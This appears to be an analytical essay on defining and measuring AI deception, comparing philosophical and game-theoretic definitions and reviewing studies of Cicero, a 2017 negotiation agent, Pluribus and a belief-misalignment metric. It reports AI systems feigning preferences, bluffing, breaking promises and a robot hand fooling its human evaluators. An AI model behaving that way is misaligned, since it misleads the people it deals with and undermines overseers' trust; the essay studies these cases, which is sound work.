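The traditional definition of deception is hard to apply to programs because it requires beliefs and intentions. Researchers can inspect Cicero's planned moves and the scores that the 2017 negotiator predicted for its messages, but neither shows what, if anything, the program intended its partner to believe.

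### Misleading to the sender's benefit

Biologists have the same difficulty with animals. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. A firefly probably has no intentions about what a male believes. In a 2010 book, Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that doesn't require intentions. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deception if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits "at the expense of the receiver".

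In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept that a deceptive signal is one that misleads to the sender's benefit, but they criticize how Skyrms defines "misleading". Suppose a ball is under the second of three cups. Someone turns over the third cup and finds it empty, which raises the probability that the ball is under the first cup from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms's definition counts this discovery as misleading because it makes a wrong cup more probable, even though it also rules out another wrong cup. Fallis and Lewis call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

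Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude, oddly, that the fireflies' signal is sneaky but no longer deceptive once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimicry. At that point, the signal indicates that a female is nearby but doesn't change the odds that she is a mate rather than a predator.

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit. He compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a sender gets 4 by sending a misleading signal, would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, and could get 12 by sending a signal that carries no information. The sender benefits by Skyrms's test, but misleading the receiver could simply be a mistake. They want the benefit to explain why the signal persists. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a similar reason for requiring a benefit at all, which is to separate signals optimised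 to mislead from those that happen to mislead on one occasion.

Reinforcement learning can provide such an explanation. On this account, a trained agent's demand for worthless items would be deceptive if training reinforced the demand because it misled partners, but not if the agent copied it from people or gained from it in some other way.

Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, since people tell white lies for the listener's good. Under that requirement, the dialogue about the books might not count as deception, because the person got 6 points and might have accepted the same division from an agent that asked only for the hats.

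Two other accounts focus on how a signal is normally used. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive if receivers would change how they respond to the signal were that use more common. The 2017 negotiator trained with a frozen partner that could not change its responses, so applying this account means asking what a partner able to learn would have done. Gregory McWhirter defines deception as a sender benefiting from using a signal differently from the rest of the population. The same negotiator's habit of opening with "I agree" and then making a counter-offer fits that definition. Fallis and Lewis reject both accounts as general definitions, partly because a sender can mislead receivers for gain without giving them a reason to change how they respond.

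### Definitions that look only at behaviour

One can also keep the words "belief" and "intention" but define them by what an agent does. Ward and colleagues did this with causal graphs of games, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a small war game. An army is strong 90% of the time, and only the army knows whether it is. It defends or retreats, and its enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which means defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

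In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it retreats. A weak army gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. Sahbane and colleagues apply three definitions to its choice:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The enemy leaves the weak army alone but would have attacked if it had known, so it believes that the army is strong.
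- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the enemy were never going to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
- One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and it does not believe the claim itself.

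The weak army meets all these conditions, so its defence is deception under the causal definition. It is not deception on Fallis and Lewis's account, because an army that always defends gives the enemy no information about its strength. The enemy puts the chance of a strong army at 90% both before and after it sees the defence. Under the causal definition, acting as if something likely were true counts as believing it, so the enemy can be said to have a false belief that the sender's signal did nothing to create.

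When every term is defined by behaviour, a computer can check whether a policy is deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tested policies in every possible situation and kept training from adopting deceptive ones. With this check, the sender learned the best honest policy in both of their games. For comparison, they also tried removing the sender's influence on the receiver during training. This worked in the war game, but the sender learned nothing in the other game, where informing the receiver was its only way to earn a reward. They caution that checking every situation may be impractical in larger games.

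Park and colleagues use a looser definition in *AI Deception*. They count a system as deceptive if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, and the pattern results from the system optimising for something other than truth. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals, or to gain anything from a particular message, so the definition covers language models that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate human text. A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, is closer to the signalling account because it requires the false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system.

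### Three tactics under four definitions

The table applies these definitions to the demand for books, to a large bet on a weak poker hand, and to a promise that Cicero planned to keep when making it but later broke.

| Definition | Demand for worthless books | Poker bluff | Broken promise in Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Unproven. The agent may simply have asked for as much as it could get. | Yes, if a person bluffs to look strong and the opponent believes it. Disputed for a program. | No. Cicero's message matched its plan at the time. |
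| Functional | Yes, if reward made such demands more common because they misled partners. Nobody has shown this. | Yes. The bet makes a weak hand seem less likely, and the bluffer gains if the opponent folds. | Unclear. The promise misled the other player and Cicero gained, but its messages were not trained on reward. |
| Causal | Yes, if the agent asked for the books to influence the person, who then acted as though it wanted them. | Yes, if the opponent folds as it would against a strong hand and would have called a weak one. | No, if Cicero was still acting on the plan it described. |
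| Behavioural | Yes, according to Park and colleagues. | Yes, according to Park and colleagues. | Yes, if it is part of a pattern that creates false beliefs. |

Bluffing comes closest to counting as deception on every definition, although the bluffer says nothing false. Park and colleagues give the example of Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, which scared its human opponents into folding by making a large bet without the best hand. The bet need not have convinced them that its hand was strong. Fallis and Lewis point out that a bluff can work by creating enough doubt, which is one reason they prefer to talk about probabilities rather than outright beliefs.

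Definitions of deception disagree most about promises. Park and colleagues divide an honest commitment into two parts, which are meaning it when making it and then keeping it. A player who breaks a sincere promise fails only the second part. The traditional and causal definitions cover only the first, so under them the North Sea messages could count as deception if Cicero was insincere when it sent them, but not if it changed its plan later. Cicero's recorded intents for that game would help to show which happened.

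In the case of the books, the intentional, functional and causal definitions all depend on why the agent made the demand and what effect it had, and nobody has established either. Park and colleagues reach a verdict anyway. But their definition also requires a pattern that tends to create false beliefs, and Lewis and colleagues did not report what the partners came to believe.

### When everyone expects a bluff

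Bluffing is so common in bargaining that calling it deception may seem wrong. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other does this. When one says "That is the highest I can go", he is not guaranteeing that the statement is true, so he is not lying on Carson's definition.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a statement's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on the statement's effect on the listener's beliefs. If every job reference exaggerates by the same amount and employers correct for it, the references contain lies that deceive nobody. Likewise, negotiators who could work out each other's real limits from the false ones they stated would be lying without deceiving each other.

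But people can expect bluffs in general without knowing which messages are bluffs. Suppose a poker pot holds two chips, and Ann is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. She can bet two chips, and Ben then calls or folds. Ann bets with all of her winning hands and half of her losing hands, so one bet in three is a bluff. If Ben calls, he gains four chips when she is bluffing and loses two when she is not, so he breaks even on average, as he would by folding. If he calls half the time, Ann's bluffs also break even, and neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

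Before Ann bets, Ben thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she has a losing hand, and after she bets he thinks the chance is 1/3. When she is bluffing, her bet moves his belief away from the truth, even though he knows exactly how often she bluffs and his beliefs are right on average.

Sobel calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another that left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. (His exact definition compares the probabilities of the true state and every other state.) A bluff is a deceptive action that the sender would not take if the receiver knew what the sender knows. Ann's bet fits both definitions. If she had not bet, Ben would have known that she had a losing hand, and if he had known that anyway, betting would only have lost her chips. The weak army's defence in the war game is also deceptive, provided the enemy would take a retreat as a sign of weakness.

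Whether a false promise about a future move counts as deception depends more on how much people trust it. Sobel discusses a model by Vincent Crawford in which one player announces a move before a zero-sum game. If both players are fully rational, the listener ignores the announcement, so a false one is a lie but deceives nobody. If some players always tell the truth and some always believe what they hear, a false announcement deceives the believers. Diplomacy is closer to the second case, since people sometimes change their orders because of what others tell them.

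The people in "Deal or No Deal" were not hardened negotiators, and Lewis and colleagues described them as generally honest. The defence that people expect bluffs is therefore weaker for the 2017 agent than for Pluribus.

Expectations may matter more for whether a bluff is wrong than for whether it is deception. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that telling an untruth to people who have expressly agreed to hear untruths is not lying, because it does not violate their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers leave such moral conditions out of the definition. Under that approach, a poker player can deceive an opponent without doing anything wrong.

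### Whether a program can deceive

Another objection is that the word "deceive" attributes a human mind to a program. Park and colleagues concede that it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, but reply that, for reducing risk, what matters is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that "would be classified as deceptive in a human". They add that debates over definitions will be little comfort if such behaviour undermines trust. Skyrms likewise wanted a theory of signals that would apply to bacteria.

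These replies justify using the word "deception", but not every claim that tends to come with it. Park and colleagues' examples include a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball by approving videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no explicit awareness of the human evaluator, yet they attribute a "deceptive plan" to the 2017 negotiator and call Cicero an "expert liar". Meeting a definition of deception that does not require goals does not show that a system had a plan. Showing a plan requires evidence about how the system chose its messages, and Cicero's design is evidence against a plan to win an ally's trust over several turns and then betray it.

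Whether an agent has something like a plan also affects what it will do next. Two negotiators might ask for worthless items equally often, one out of a habit learned in training and the other because it predicts how its partner will respond. If partners stop falling for the tactic, the first will keep using it, while the second may find another way to mislead them. Sahbane and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The 2017 negotiator had only a limited form of this ability because its rollouts relied on a fixed model of its partner.

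The traditional definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe the listener is a person, so under it nobody can knowingly lie to a robot. The people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games knew that some of their opponents were programs, yet they labelled some of their messages to Cicero as lies. They evidently decided what counted as a lie by what they said and why, regardless of what they thought about the recipient's mind.

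### Measuring how far a listener is misled

Abdulhai and colleagues avoid the question of intention by measuring a conversation's effect on the listener. Their 2025 measure, belief misalignment, is

(‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖) / n

Here φ lists the relevant facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and b gives a language model's estimate of the probability the listener assigns to each fact before and after the conversation. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent.

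Suppose the person in the dialogue about the books starts with no idea what the agent values. The agent then asks for the books and hats but not the ball, and the person's beliefs change like this:

| Claim | Truth | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values the books | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The agent values the hats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The agent values the ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
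| Total distance from the truth | | 1.5 | 1.1 |

This message scores −0.4, so the person is better informed overall. The demand misled the person about the books but gave accurate information about the hats and the ball. To detect a feigned preference, researchers would need to look separately at the belief about the books, where the error rose by 0.4.

Abdulhai and colleagues' eight language models took on three tasks besides "Deal or No Deal". A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encouraged a patient to live more healthily, and a charity worker asked for a donation. A language model that knew the facts also judged each message separately. The table gives average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and their correlation with human ratings of how deceptive the dialogues were:

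| Task | Messages judged deceptive | Messages judged false | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.364 | 0.389 | 0.419 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.124 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| Charity | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.512 |
| "Deal or No Deal" | 0.395 | 0.398 | 0.362 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.672 | 0.609 | 0.788 |

Bargaining has the highest share of deceptive messages but the lowest belief misalignment, while charity has few deceptive messages and the highest misalignment. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, matches the average share of deceptive messages rather than belief misalignment, the measure the researchers prefer.

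Belief misalignment agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.788, but the ratings covered only 60 dialogues, 15 from each task, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The next-best measure scored 0.738, and it tracks only how much the listener's beliefs changed, whether towards the truth or away from it. The ratings therefore support measuring effects on the listener, but they are too few to establish which measure of those effects is best.

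The rescaled scores are also easy to misread. The original measure can be negative, as in the example with the books. If the rescaling stretches the whole range evenly, a score of 0.5 means no change, and the average bargaining conversation, which scored below that, left the listener better informed. A score of 0.362 does not mean that 36% of messages were deceptive.

The eight models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1, all came out in 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' 2026 price negotiations used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the ratings measured the honesty of what agents said and are not directly comparable with a measure of what listeners believed.

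Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to train deception out of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the house-viewing task:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Larger instruction-tuned Llama, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Base model after imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Base model trained for reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
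| Base model trained against misalignment, best result | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training against misalignment lowered the score to 0.11, which is 77.6% below the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Telling a model to be truthful was less effective, and the larger Llama had the worst score in the table despite that instruction. The researchers say that their training did not significantly reduce task performance, but average reward was about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Imitating filtered dialogues reduced misalignment less and kept the reward at 0.52. The researchers used the same measure for training and evaluation, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the language model that estimated the listener's beliefs.

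The model trained for reward alone had a misalignment of 0.44, close to the base model's 0.42, but its reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Because the training did not produce a better seller, the result cannot show whether a seller that learned to earn more would do so by misleading buyers.
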